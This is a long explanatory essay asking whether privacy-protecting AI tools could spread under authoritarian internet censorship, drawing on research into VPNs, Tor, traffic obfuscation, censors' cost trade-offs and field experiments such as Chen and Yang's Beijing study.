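# Could privacy- and freedom-protecting AI tools spread under authoritarian blocking? Lessons from censorship circumvention

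## How blocking and circumvention work, and what counts as a protective AI tool

Internet censorship is the deliberate blocking or slowing of online services by a state, or by network operators acting on its orders. People get around it with circumvention tools, the best known of which are virtual private networks (VPNs), proxies and the Tor network. Censors and tool makers have worked against each other for more than two decades, and researchers have recorded in some detail who uses the tools, how censors detect them and who pays for them. AI assistants are much newer. A journalist in a country that blocks foreign services might want an assistant to translate leaked documents or explain a story that local media leave out, without the state or the company behind the assistant reading the conversation. There is no long record of whether such tools spread under those conditions, and the closest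 available substitute is the record of circumvention tools.

Restrictions on internet freedom are common. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest edition of the yearly Freedom on the Net survey by the US non-profit Freedom House, reported that internet freedom had declined for the sixteenth year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries surveyed and improved in 8. Iran joined China and Myanmar as the lowest-rated countries. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 other countries this year, so these counts are not directly comparable with those in earlier editions. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries rated Free, though the remainder includes people in countries that Freedom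 House did not assess. *Tunnel Vision* (Baker, Berglund and colleagues, 2025) found that people in at least 21 of 72 countries had encountered blocks on circumvention tools in the previous five years.

### From the phone to the foreign server

The censor, meaning the state body or network operator that does the blocking, can act before the journalist connects. The journalist usually gets the app from Apple's or Google's store, and Baker and colleagues found governments forcing store operators to remove circumvention tools.

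When a user opens the app, the phone sends the service's domain name to a resolver, a server in the Domain Name System (DNS) that returns the matching numerical address. Internet providers often run the resolver, and by default the query travels unencrypted, so the censor can drop it or send back a false address, such as that of a page announcing the block. Queries can be encrypted, but censors in China, Iran and Kazakhstan have targeted the servers that answer encrypted queries, according to *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods* (Master and Spafford, 2026).

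Once the phone has the right address, it sends packets of data there, and every packet carries that address unencrypted. A censor can keep a list of forbidden addresses and drop any packets sent to them. But large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same ranges of addresses, so a block aimed at one site also blocks the others. This harm to permitted traffic and business is usually called collateral damage. For instance, Chinese regulators consider Google Scholar a legal service, yet the Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, blocks it along with the rest of Google.

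Next the phone and the server set up encryption, normally with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects secure websites. The first message usually names the site in plain text. Deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the content and pattern of traffic as well as its address, can read that name and cut the connection. Firefox and Chrome can now encrypt the name, but only if the website supports this too. China blocked every connection that used an earlier version of this encryption, presumably because so few websites depended on it.

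Once encryption starts, the network can't read the text, but the size, timing and direction of the packets remain visible, and software can learn to recognise a circumvention tool from them. A censor that suspects a server can also use active probing, which means connecting to the server while posing as a user and observing how it responds.

Governments can also slow a service down, which leaves users unsure whether to blame the state or a bad connection. In March 2021, Russian operators slowed Twitter connections to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second after the company refused to comply with about 28,000 removal orders. Master and Spafford report that Twitter eventually took down 91 per cent of the material and the authorities lifted some of the limits. Such speeds make a feed full of pictures and video nearly unusable, but they would still carry a typed conversation with an AI assistant,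 so the same measure would put much less pressure on an AI company.

The most extreme form of blocking is the shutdown, which Iran imposed on most of its population for about 88 days in 2026. Russia has prepared a selective version. Since September 2025 it has kept a register of "socially significant services" that providers should keep running while the rest of the internet is off, including state media and the state-owned messenger Max. A rule that blocks everything except approved sites or users is called an allowlist. Vesteinsson notes that during restrictions in May 2026, people could not reach some of the sites on Russia's list either.

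### VPNs, proxies and Tor

A VPN encrypts the phone's traffic and sends it to a server abroad, which passes it on. The censor sees one encrypted connection to the VPN server, with the address and name of the real destination hidden inside. The user must now trust the VPN company, which can see much of what the internet provider used to see. Engineers designed VPNs to link networks securely, not to hide that a VPN is in use. Most of the standard protocols begin with recognisable plain text, as Wu, Du and colleagues point out in *obfsgen* (2026), so deep packet inspection finds them easily. Many brands also share a protocol, so a single rule can block them all. In Russia, the search for VPNs has spread beyond network operators. The research group RKS Global found that many mainstream Russian services check their own users for signs of VPN traffic.

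A proxy is a simpler intermediary that forwards requests and replies between the user and a website, often for a single application such as a browser. The connection to it may or may not use encryption. In China, underground sellers bundle access to encrypted proxies into subscriptions that users call "airports". The difference between a proxy and a VPN matters little to most users. Psiphon and Lantern, two free and open-source tools, combine VPN functions with additional ways to disguise traffic.

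Tor passes traffic through several volunteer-run relays, with a layer of encryption for each, so that no single relay can reveal both who the user is and which site they are visiting. The list of ordinary relays is public, which makes them easy to block, so the Tor Project also hands out unlisted relays called bridges, and its Snowflake system turns volunteers' browsers into entry points. The Great Firewall has routinely probed suspected bridges. In obfs4, Tor's default disguise, a user's software has to prove that it has a secret specific to that bridge, and a probe without the secret reveals little. It is hard to get the secret to strangers who need it without also giving it to a censor posing as one of them.

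### Three disguises

Obfuscation is the practice of disguising circumvention traffic, and Wu and colleagues sort the classic methods into randomisation, mimicry and tunnelling.

Randomisation encrypts every byte, including the opening exchange, so that the traffic matches no known protocol. Both obfs4 and Shadowsocks, an encrypted proxy protocol, work this way. The method suits a network where the censor blocks only known tools, but it fails against an allowlist, which lets through only approved traffic. Most ordinary protocols contain some readable structure, so censors now also run statistical tests that flag traffic with none.

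Mimicry disguises traffic as a protocol that the censor permits. SkypeMorph made Tor traffic resemble a Skype call, and StegoTorus imitated web browsing. But a real application has many behaviors to copy, including how it reacts to errors, and the censor needs to find only one that the imitation gets wrong. For this reason, Houmansadr and colleagues judged the approach "fundamentally flawed" in 2013.

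Tunnelling puts the hidden data inside a genuine session of a permitted application, such as a video call, rather than imitating the application. The most popular tools today, among them Trojan, VLESS and NaiveProxy, do something similar with TLS. They use the encryption code of common browsers, so their bytes look like those of a visit to any secure website, and a censor could not block TLS outright without enormous collateral damage. China nonetheless began blocking TLS-based tunnels in 2022. Researchers have since found that traffic patterns can reveal a tunnel. For example, a tunnel adds round trips, and its first bursts of data are larger than normal. Adding padding or delay cannot fix this, because it makes the bursts bigger and the pauses longer.

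### Where the AI runs

A protective AI tool is an AI system that people use mainly to guard their privacy, their security or their access to information. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York advocacy group, runs an AI programme with such uses in mind. Where the computing happens matters most to the journalist, because it largely determines who can read the text and what a censor can block.

A hosted AI service such as ChatGPT runs on a company's servers. TLS protects a message on its way there, but once it arrives it is in plain text and can be inspected or stored, as *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) observes of chatbots in general. Some companies reduce this exposure. Proton, the Swiss email provider, encrypts the conversations that users of its assistant Lumo store with it. According to a participant in a Privacy Guides forum thread, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike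 wants to do for AI what he did for messaging*, Proton still has access to the text before encrypting it. This comment is not an audit, but any model on an ordinary server has to work on readable text, even if the text is encrypted afterwards.

Private inference is meant to remove that moment of exposure. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a computer where the processor keeps the memory encrypted. The keys stay inside the chip, so even the machine's operator cannot read the data, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. In the protocol that Biderman and colleagues describe, the user's device and the sealed region first agree on a temporary shared key. The region then proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip running in confidential mode, a step called attestation. After that, messages are encrypted and signed, and each carries a one-time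 number that stops an attacker from replaying an old one. Confer, an assistant from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, takes this general approach. The journalist still has to trust the chip maker and the code inside the sealed region, and the censor can still see and cut the connection to the server.

A model that runs on the journalist's own device needs no such connection. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, and the smallest of Google's Gemma models fit on a phone. After the download, censors have no lookup to falsify or traffic to inspect, and the assistant keeps working through an internet shutdown. Publishing code or weights so that anyone can copy and run them is called open diffusion, and much circumvention software has spread this way. However, a phone holds a far smaller model than a data centre does, and police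 who seize and unlock the device may find the conversations on it. A model trained to omit political information also keeps those omissions when it runs offline, and Vesteinsson notes concerns that AI models can reinforce the censorship practices of states such as Russia and China.

AI can also run inside a circumvention tool without the user ever talking to it. For the obfsgen system, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, of about 7 million parameters, on the sizes and timings of 23.4 million connections from a university network. The model sets when the tunnel sends data and how much, whether or not the user's application has anything to send, and padding fills the gaps. To test the disguise, the researchers tried to detect the tunnel with several classifiers, as a censor would. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random tunnel connection as more suspicious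 than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Classifiers trained to spot existing tunnels scored 1 against those tunnels and at most 0.58 against obfsgen. Classifiers trained only on normal traffic, which flag anything that departs from it, did somewhat better against obfsgen, scoring up to 0.64.

A censor that obtained the model's weights scored as high as 0.84. But when it wrongly flagged only 0.6 per cent of normal connections, an estimate of what the Great Firewall has tolerated, it caught at most about 8 per cent of obfsgen's. Over 50 connections, that is roughly four flags for an obfsgen user and, on average, fewer than one for anybody else, which may well be enough to identify the user. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that obfsgen does not yet hide patterns across connections. They ran their tests on a laboratory network. Obfsgen also reduces speed, and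 at a typical long-distance delay one connection carried about a third of what the server's application wrote.

### The state's block and the company's

Even if the journalist gets past the state's blocking, the company may refuse to serve them. A refusal aimed at users from certain countries is called a geoblock. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* is in effect an allowlist, and it does not track repression, since it includes Afghanistan and Azerbaijan. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that using its services from anywhere else, or offering access to them there, may lead it to block or suspend the account. The warning about offering access covers resellers, the intermediaries who sell access where the provider does not.

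In July 2024 OpenAI ended API access for users in China and other unsupported countries. It had apparently been answering requests from these countries anyway, but *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it refused them when it detected a VPN. A VPN that gets a user past the state's block can therefore cause OpenAI to refuse the user's requests.

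Usually only the state blocks circumvention tools. Their makers want users in Iran and China and built the tools for them, so they have no reason to suspend an account for being in Tehran. But the tools do depend on other companies. Some used to disguise their traffic by addressing it to a permitted domain on a large cloud platform, a technique called domain fronting, until Google and Amazon reconfigured their systems to stop it.

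| Tool | Who can read the text | State's block | Provider's geoblock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service (ChatGPT, Lumo) | The company | Can cut every use | Applies if the company sets one |
| Private inference (Confer) | The user alone, if the hardware and code are sound | Can cut every use | Applies if the company sets one |
| Open-weight model on a device (Gemma) | Whoever controls the device | Can hinder the download only | Weak, since copies circulate |
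| AI inside a circumvention tool (obfsgen) | The AI handles no conversation | The tool exists to defeat it | None as a rule |

Because of these differences, a lesson from circumvention applies to an AI tool only if its cause is also present for that tool. TLS tunnels have lasted because a censor that blocked TLS would also cut off banks and shops. A chatbot at its own web address lacks this protection, since the censor can block that address and harm almost nobody else, but an assistant inside an office suite that local firms rely on might have a good deal of it. Active probing matters to a private inference service that tries to hide its servers, but not to a model running on a laptop. Platform substitution, in which domestic, censored services that most people find good enough replace blocked foreign ones, depends on the quality of the domestic product. China's search engines and social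 networks were good enough, and the country now has capable chatbots, so the cause seems to be present there.

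## Models of what a censor will block and when a tool spreads

When a censor closes a channel, it stops the circumvention traffic inside and loses the permitted traffic as well. Elahi, Doucette and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for the Game-theoretic Analysis of Censorship Resistance*, expressed this trade-off as an inequality. Take some channel, such as all the video calls crossing a border, and let c be the share of its traffic that is circumvention. Let a be what the censor gains by stopping one unit of circumvention, and b what it loses by stopping one unit of permitted traffic. Closing the channel pays when

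a × c > b × (1 − c), or equivalently c > b ÷ (a + b).

If a censor cares nine times as much about a unit of circumvention as about a unit of permitted traffic, it closes the channel once circumvention passes 10 per cent of the channel's traffic. If it cares 99 times as much, the limit drops to 1 per cent.

This gives a tool's makers a reason to limit the traffic they send. If they expected to use the channel only once, they would send as much as they could. Over an indefinite period, they do better by staying under the limit and spreading their traffic across several channels in proportion to each channel's size. Elahi and colleagues also found that the censor can pose as users and flood the tool with fake traffic. This uses up the room under the limit without blocking any permitted traffic.

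### Hiding behind traffic the economy needs

Tool makers can't do much about a, but they can raise b by putting their traffic where a block would hurt businesses. *Collateral Freedom* (Robinson, Yu and An, 2013) makes the best-known case for this, based on a survey of 1,175 people in China who used circumvention tools. The most widely used tool was GoAgent, a proxy that ran on Google's cloud and shared its addresses with Gmail and Google's business software. China falsified the DNS answers for the domain that hosted such proxies, but GoAgent could connect straight to the shared addresses, and blocking those would have cut off companies too. VPNs were the next most used, and they relied on the same protocols that multinational firms used to reach their head offices. Tor had little commercial use, so China could block it without hurting businesses, and it had lost about 85 per cent of its users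 there.

The survey cannot show how common each tool was in China, because two of the people who passed it on recruited 906 of the respondents, and nearly two-thirds of the sample were students or worked in information technology. But it is still useful for comparing the tools, since they all faced the same censor at the same time. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also fits the argument. It encrypted all its pages, so the censor had to allow or block the whole site. China blocked it in January 2013, probably over a few users' posts, and restored it after an outcry from Chinese programmers.

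Robinson and colleagues warned that a platform is more likely to be blocked as more circumvention traffic runs through it. They also expected the protection to be weak in states that value growth less, such as Cuba, or that depend on natural resources, such as Iran. The Great Firewall now blocks Google altogether. Either a rise in c or a fall in b could have caused this, and the survey does not show which did.

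*Block-A-Mole* (Maiti, 2026) offers one reason why b might fall over time. It gives the censor a "collateral budget", the largest share of a cloud company's addresses that the censor will block before the domestic damage becomes unacceptable. As domestic clouds replace foreign ones, blocking foreign addresses does less damage, so hosting the tool there protects it less. Domain names never offered much protection, because blocking a name that only the tool uses does almost no other damage. If the censor blocks the tool's domains faster than its makers register new ones, the tool can't stay reliably reachable, however quickly its servers change addresses. Maiti's simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't establish that any real censor behaves this way. The approach also fails if every hosting company refuses to host the tool.

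A censor's decision to block a tool also depends on its filtering equipment. In 2018 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor tried to stop the messenger Telegram by blocking millions of addresses in Amazon's and Google's clouds. The block disrupted many unrelated services while Telegram stayed reachable (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026, *Towards a Russian Internet?*). Russia has since had providers install centrally controlled filtering equipment, and most Russians now need a VPN or another workaround to open Telegram. The state is probably more willing to block Telegram now because the war in Ukraine gave it more reason to control what people read and the new equipment does less damage to other services.

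### When a state accepts the cost

A high b protects a tool only while a does not rise too far above it. Iran's shutdown from 28 February to 26 May 2026 is the clearest recent case of a state accepting the economic damage. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that Iran's communications minister had put the damage from disruption at 5 trillion tomans (about $38 million) a day in January. RFE/RL reports that in April an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 to $40 million a day and indirect damage at $70 to $80 million. These are rough estimates, and the ministry called its own figure an initial one. At $38 million a day, the damage over 88 days would come to about $3.3 billion.

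An article from the University of Melbourne, *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever*, argues that such costs limit what the government can do, since blocking VPNs and secure web traffic also disrupts payments, login checks and company email. If there is a limit, it is longer than 88 days. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 September a deputy communications minister said the state would have to cut the electricity in a crisis if Starlink, the satellite internet service, became widespread in Iran. Hiding among business traffic would not help against a government willing to do this.

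A state can also separate the traffic it wants from the rest. Once important businesses have their own connection, blocking everyone else's does the state much less harm. Robinson and colleagues anticipated this separation in China, where new rules required VPN customers to register under their real names, which made it easier to tell companies from private users. Internet Policy Review's *The price of access* describes a tiered, paid system in Iran that gives users different levels of access.

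### Why rare traffic is hard to pick out

A censor would usually rather block only circumvention traffic, which requires a detector. Suppose a network carries 10 million connections and 0.5 per cent of them (50,000) are circumvention. A detector that catches 95 per cent of these flags 47,500. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9.95 million ordinary connections, that adds 99,500 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the flagged connections are ordinary traffic.

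| False-alarm rate | Circumvention flagged | Ordinary connections flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47,500 | 99,500 | 32% |
| 0.6% | 47,500 | 59,700 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 47,500 | 995 | 98% |

The middle row uses Wu and colleagues' estimate of the rate the Great Firewall has tolerated. The table favors the censor, because a real detector with fewer false alarms usually also catches less circumvention.

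At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the censor loses about 2.1 ordinary connections for each circumvention connection it stops. By the inequality, the detector is worth using only if the censor values stopping a circumvention connection at more than about 2.1 times the loss of an ordinary one. Blocking the whole channel without a detector would require a ratio of 199. If the censor already has this detector, blocking the rest of the channel would stop only the 2,500 circumvention connections the detector missed, and the required ratio rises to about 3,900. Good detectors therefore make a total block less attractive, and a tool that defeats them makes a total block more attractive again.

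Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, tested ways to detect circumvention using more than 60 million connections from a university network, including Tor traffic they generated. They rebuilt a published detector for obfs4, which disguises Tor traffic. When half the connections were circumvention, 97 per cent of the detector's flags were correct, but this fell to 3 per cent with one circumvention connection per 1,000 ordinary ones. A neural network cut the share of ordinary connections wrongly flagged to 0.29 per cent, but at the same ratio only about a quarter of its flags were correct.

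The researchers then judged servers instead of single connections. The neural network flags an ordinary server once in a few hundred connections but flags a Tor bridge almost every time, so a censor can count the flags for each server over many connections before judging it. With one connection per server, the method mistook more than a thousand ordinary servers for bridges. After about 30 connections per server, it mistook fewer than one on average and still found all of the researchers' bridges. There were only 15 of these bridges, and all the traffic came from a single university network, so the perfect detection rate may not hold elsewhere. But the counts need very little storage, and the method's logic doesn't depend on the network being small.

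Rarity thus protects a single connection much better than it protects a server that stays at one address. Temporary servers, such as those run by Snowflake's volunteers, rarely receive enough connections for the count to be informative. In the simulations in *The Game Has Changed* (Fares, Fulsundar and Hopper, 2026), simple schemes built on short-lived proxies performed very well. Better disguise also helps. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) made each proxy's traffic resemble that of a particular real website, which cut the share that one detection method caught from over 85 per cent to about 3 per cent, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. In the example above, that would mean 1,500 correct flags and 99,500 wrong ones. However, a detector trained on imitations of every one of those websites caught 77 per cent.

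### Censorship that leaks on purpose

These models all treat each connection that gets through as a loss for the censor. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, argues that censorship can succeed without being complete. Having to spend even a little extra time, money or effort puts off most people, because they don't want the blocked material very much, and a flood of other content distracts them. Determined people still get through, which the state can tolerate as long as they remain few.

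The users Robinson and colleagues call "simplicity-first" behave this way. They open a blocked page if it takes one click through a web proxy, but they won't install anything. If Roberts is right, the censor's detection problem is also easier. A detector set to stop only three in ten circumvention connections would raise few false alarms, but a tool that failed that often would lose many of its casual users.

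Another reason to leave gaps is that a ruler who suppresses free media too hard loses information needed to govern, according to Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), whose work D'Ortona and colleagues summarise. Without independent reporting, local officials have little reason to perform well, because nobody at the top finds out when they don't. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found a matching pattern on Chinese social media, where censors let much criticism of the government stand but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

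This restraint covers speech the state can read. The central government can learn about a corrupt mayor from a public complaint, but not from one typed into a private chatbot. The need for information therefore gives a government little reason to tolerate private AI, and some reason to steer people towards domestic chatbots whose logs it can inspect. But censors may see less need to stop a conversation with a chatbot than a group chat, because one person talking to a chatbot doesn't organise a crowd.

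### When a tool spreads

A tool that survives blocking still has to find users. As an illustration, and not an estimate from data, suppose that each user recruits a fixed number of new users per month for as long as the tool works for them. The tool grows if

recruits per user per month × months of useful life > 1.

If each user recruits 0.2 others a month and the tool stays useful to them for four months, each brings in 0.8 others. A thousand first users recruit 800, who recruit 640, and the tool dies out after about 5,000 people have tried it. If it stays useful for eight months, each user brings in 1.6 others, so the first thousand recruit 1,600, who recruit 2,560. At this recruitment rate, the tool must stay useful for more than five months to keep spreading, so a censor can stop its spread by reliably breaking it every four months.

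Friction affects the other factor, since people seldom recommend software that is slow or hard to install. Chen and Yang (2019) found in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that information spread only a little between people in their experiment in China, though passing on news differs from passing on a tool.

Each new user also raises c in the blocking inequality, so a tool that spreads within one channel moves closer to the point where the censor gains more than it loses by closing that channel. To keep growing, the tool needs more channels or ones that carry more permitted traffic.

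### The weakest assumptions

The weakest part of these models is their assumptions about what the censor values. Elahi and colleagues assume that both sides know a and b and that the censor can tell how much circumvention gets through. They leave out public anger and foreign reactions, although they note that the censor's losses from errors may climb steeply once users notice that something is broken. Fares and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers need better models of what censors want. *Obscura* (Vilalonga, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies consistently find censors favouring cost-effective techniques, which gives some support to the idea that they weigh costs. But censors could prefer cheap equipment and still not care about private firms' losses.

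Because nobody can observe *a* directly, the inequality can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Whether or not China blocks a service, we can infer from its decision whether stopping the service mattered more than the drawbacks of blocking it. The fairest tests compare two tools under the same censor at the same time, as with GoAgent and Tor, or look at one censor before and after the drawbacks of a block changed.

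A different weakness of the spread condition is that it treats each user as losing access separately, when a successful block often cuts off everybody on the same day. An average useful life of eight months does little to help a tool spread if the tool stops working for all its users in month three, before most of them have recruited anyone.

### What the models predict for AI tools

To a censor, private inference and an ordinary hosted service both look like a connection to a known company's server, so they can be treated together. If the service has its own domain, the censor can block it without a detector, and the base-rate problem arises only when users reach the service through a VPN or a reseller. Blocking the domain may harm few other sites, but it also cuts off the chatbot's business users, who count as permitted traffic, just as GitHub's programmers did. How much it matters that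 they lose access depends on whether a domestic chatbot can do the same work.

A censor can attack a model that runs on the user's device only at the download. If the site that hosts the model also serves the country's software developers, b is high there too. Once downloaded, the model can keep working for years. If it stays useful for 24 months, it meets the spread condition when each user recruits slightly more than one other person in that time. If such models still fail to spread, the cause is probably friction or low demand rather than blocking, as Roberts's argument would suggest.

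AI inside a circumvention tool mainly lowers the share of connections that a detector catches. That could extend the tool's useful life from four months to eight and make its use grow instead of decline. AI helps less in protecting a fixed server, because a censor can still find the server by counting the connections its detector catches, or learn of it some other way.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
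|---|---|
| Foreign chatbots stay open longer in countries without a good domestic one | Such countries block them just as early |
| Under the same censor, an assistant inside widely used office software outlasts a stand-alone chatbot | The censor blocks both together |
| Censors act sooner against AI features for organising groups than against critical private chats | They treat the two alike |
| In a crisis, hosted services go down whatever businesses lose, and models on devices keep working | Foreign hosted services stay open through shutdowns |
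| Models on devices remain a minority choice even where nobody blocks the download | Casual users adopt them in large numbers |
| AI-made disguises help tools with short-lived servers more than tools with fixed ones | Fixed servers with the same disguise last as long |

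## Field experiments and sudden bans: what makes people start

Friction or low demand can keep people from using a circumvention tool, and usage figures alone can't show which is responsible. Researchers can test this with an experiment that gives a random group of people a good tool for free and records what they do with it. Chen and Yang, economists at Peking University and Harvard, ran such an experiment in Beijing from late 2015 to April 2017.

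### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates, most of them at one of China's top-ranked universities, without mentioning circumvention. Of these, 331 already used a circumvention tool and were followed only for comparison. A lottery gave 963 of the other 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to a premium tool that normally cost $25 a month. The tool took less than a minute to set up, worked on phones and computers, and didn't require users to sign in each time.

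Of the 963 students given the tool, 650 also received four months of encouragement to read blocked foreign news. For the first two months, they got newsletters that introduced foreign news sites and described how differently those sites covered sensitive events. Over the next two, they got four quizzes and could earn $2.50 for each one they answered correctly. The answers took a couple of minutes to find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. A further 328 students got the encouragement without the tool, and the last 185 got neither.

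Only 55 per cent of the students given access alone ever activated the tool, despite repeated reminders. Chen and Yang also gave some students a year of Youku, a Chinese video service, as a decoy, and 86 per cent of those activated it within a week, so the low uptake wasn't simply due to students ignoring the researchers' messages. About 73 per cent of the students who activated the circumvention tool went on to use it actively, or roughly 40 per cent of everyone who got it without encouragement.

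These active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than one in 20 of them regularly read foreign news, and the rest didn't read more of it over the following months.

The newsletters made no visible difference to what the encouraged students read, but the quizzes did. While the quizzes ran, students in this group who had activated the tool spent 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, up from almost nothing. The newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9. The students kept reading for the rest of the experiment, long after the payments had stopped. Their reading time rose to more than two and a half times its average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media left out.

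When the free subscriptions ended, Chen and Yang offered everyone the tool for $4.50 a month. Of the encouraged students, 23 per cent paid, and 52 per cent either paid or planned to buy another tool. Fewer than 1 per cent of the control group bought it. Nearly 21 per cent of the students who had received access without encouragement also intended to renew, although hardly any of them had read the news. They presumably wanted to keep using Google and social media.

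The encouraged students' knowledge and beliefs also changed. On seven questions about recent events that domestic media had left out, they got about 0.9 more right than students who had not read foreign news. Their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and they expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, 0.9 percentage points less than the other students expected. But they also became too optimistic about American growth. Among the other students, 21.1 per cent planned to attend graduate school abroad. The share was 13.5 percentage points higher among the encouraged students, but they were no more likely to report having joined a protest.

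Encouragement without the tool changed almost nothing, so these effects probably came from reading foreign news rather than from the researchers' approval of it. About 24 per cent of participants left before the final survey, at similar rates in each group.

### Why free access did so little

Fear of punishment explains the results poorly. An extra $2.50 would hardly have changed the mind of a student who feared the police. The students also knew that the tool logged their browsing under an anonymous number, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it to look at pornography at least once. Lack of awareness doesn't explain the results either, because the newsletters told the students about foreign newspapers and they still didn't read any.

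Chen and Yang conclude that the students mostly underestimated what they would learn from foreign outlets. At the start, all the students estimated how much a foreign outlet would add to a story they had already read in a domestic one. Those who already used circumvention tools gave higher estimates than the rest. The encouraged students' estimates rose during the experiment, while the control group continued to think foreign outlets added little.

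Chen and Yang model this as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler who believes that a machine pays badly never plays it, so never learns that the belief is wrong. Paying the gambler to play a few times can correct the belief for good. They acknowledge that habit, or a one-time mental effort that the payments helped students get over, could also explain the result, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

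In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang added that students who had grown up with a blocked internet had an alternative web that suited many of them, and little idea what to look for outside it. This is how users experience platform substitution, and it implies that a tool can be free, fast and easy to install without changing what most people read.

### From one student to a campus

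Low demand for foreign news would matter less if the students who did read it had told everyone else. Chen and Yang tested this in the dormitories, where students live four to a room. Students were about 12 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if a roommate followed foreign news and knew about it. The gap was larger for the Panama Papers. Among students without access, 56 per cent of those with no informed roommate could answer a question about them, compared with 78 per cent of those with one.

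Chen and Yang suggest several reasons why so little information spread. Talking about censored news may feel riskier than reading it, and a roommate who hasn't heard of an event can't ask about it. Informed students also tended to assume that everyone else already knew. But an earlier experiment at Harvard found that politically neutral information spread at almost the same rate, 10.3 per cent, so much of the silence may have nothing to do with censorship.

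The tools may pass between roommates more easily than the news does. Before the experiment, 75 per cent of existing users had at least one roommate who also used a circumvention tool, compared with 27 per cent of non-users. If 22 per cent of students used the tools, as at the leading university, and users were spread randomly across rooms, about half of each group would have had such a roommate. The universities assign the rooms, probably at random within each department and year, so friends choosing to live together can't explain the pattern, though differences between departments might explain some of it.

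To estimate what would happen on a larger scale, Chen and Yang built a simulation from these results and asked how many students would know about the Panama Papers under different policies:

| Policy for all students | Share who would know about the Panama Papers |
|---|---|
| No change | About 65% |
| Free access | About 68% |
| Free access and temporary encouragement | 98% |
| The same, after the subsidy ends | Over 90% |

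The small effect of free access is the firmest of these results because it follows directly from how few students read the news without encouragement. The last row assumes that 72 per cent of newly exposed students would pay to keep their access. In the experiment, only 23 per cent paid for the tool on offer, or 52 per cent counting those who planned to buy another one. The simulation also uses a story that spread unusually well between roommates, and it assumes that the government's behavior wouldn't change, though Chen and Yang expect that giving everybody access would provoke a crackdown. They conclude that Chinese censorship is robust while demand stays low but could become fragile if demand rose.

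The students were young, technically able and mostly at an elite university, so a new tool should have been easier for them to use than for most people. But many came from families that did well under the existing system, and students who were poorer or less informed changed their views more. The students' reading figures were low, but the wider population might therefore read more than they did.

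### Emails to people who had not asked

The students in Beijing had agreed to take part in a study, unlike most people a tool maker wants to reach. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the head of a computer networking firm and a few colleagues built Mail2Ru to send ordinary Russians emails about the war. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Julia Minson, who studies disagreement there, liked the idea but thought the messages could work much better. In an essay for Time, she argued that the most forceful claims about Russian atrocities were more likely to harden people's resistance than to start a conversation. Her group began rewriting the emails to be shorter and clearer, and to show more openness to the reader's views.

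Minson, Erlich and colleagues (2026) tested such advice in *Countering Authoritarian Censorship via Grassroots Communication Campaigns*. They invited behavioral scientists to write messages that would persuade Russians to watch an uncensored video about the invasion, then randomly assigned about 260,000 people to one of eleven messages or one of two control conditions. Most of the messages did no better than the controls. The best one nearly doubled engagement with the video, and it worked again when the researchers repeated the test six months later. A third study, on why it worked, gave early evidence that being respectful and receptive towards people with opposing views helps.

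With equal groups, each message would have gone to about 20,000 people. If 1 per cent of them would have watched anyway, the best message would double that number, adding around 200 viewers. Email is cheap enough that this can still be worth doing, and even weak messages reached large audiences in absolute terms. But installing a tool and returning to it takes more effort than clicking on one video, and in Beijing it was repeated visits that changed what students read.

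The lesson for anyone promoting a protective AI tool is to test several messages on real recipients before choosing one. Persuasion specialists wrote the eleven treatments, and most of them guessed wrong about what would work.

### When a block breaks a habit

Censors sometimes create demand for circumvention tools, which promoters struggle to do. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) used the block as a natural experiment. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Instagram no longer opened there without a circumvention tool, so anybody still posting from the mainland had to be using one.

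The number of people posting on Instagram each day in Hobbs and Roberts's sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53 per cent carried on. Many of them seem to have been new to circumvention. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before the block to the sixth on the day itself. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes a discussion forum where users at one point posted several new VPN tutorials a minute. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram, but this depends on guesses about how many users post and how many tag their location. The 53 per cent is likely too high for Instagram users as a whole, because people who post are probably keener than those who only look.

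These people could have installed a VPN at any time, according to an article from the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded body that supports circumvention tools. They did so only when they lost something they used every day. Those who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left.

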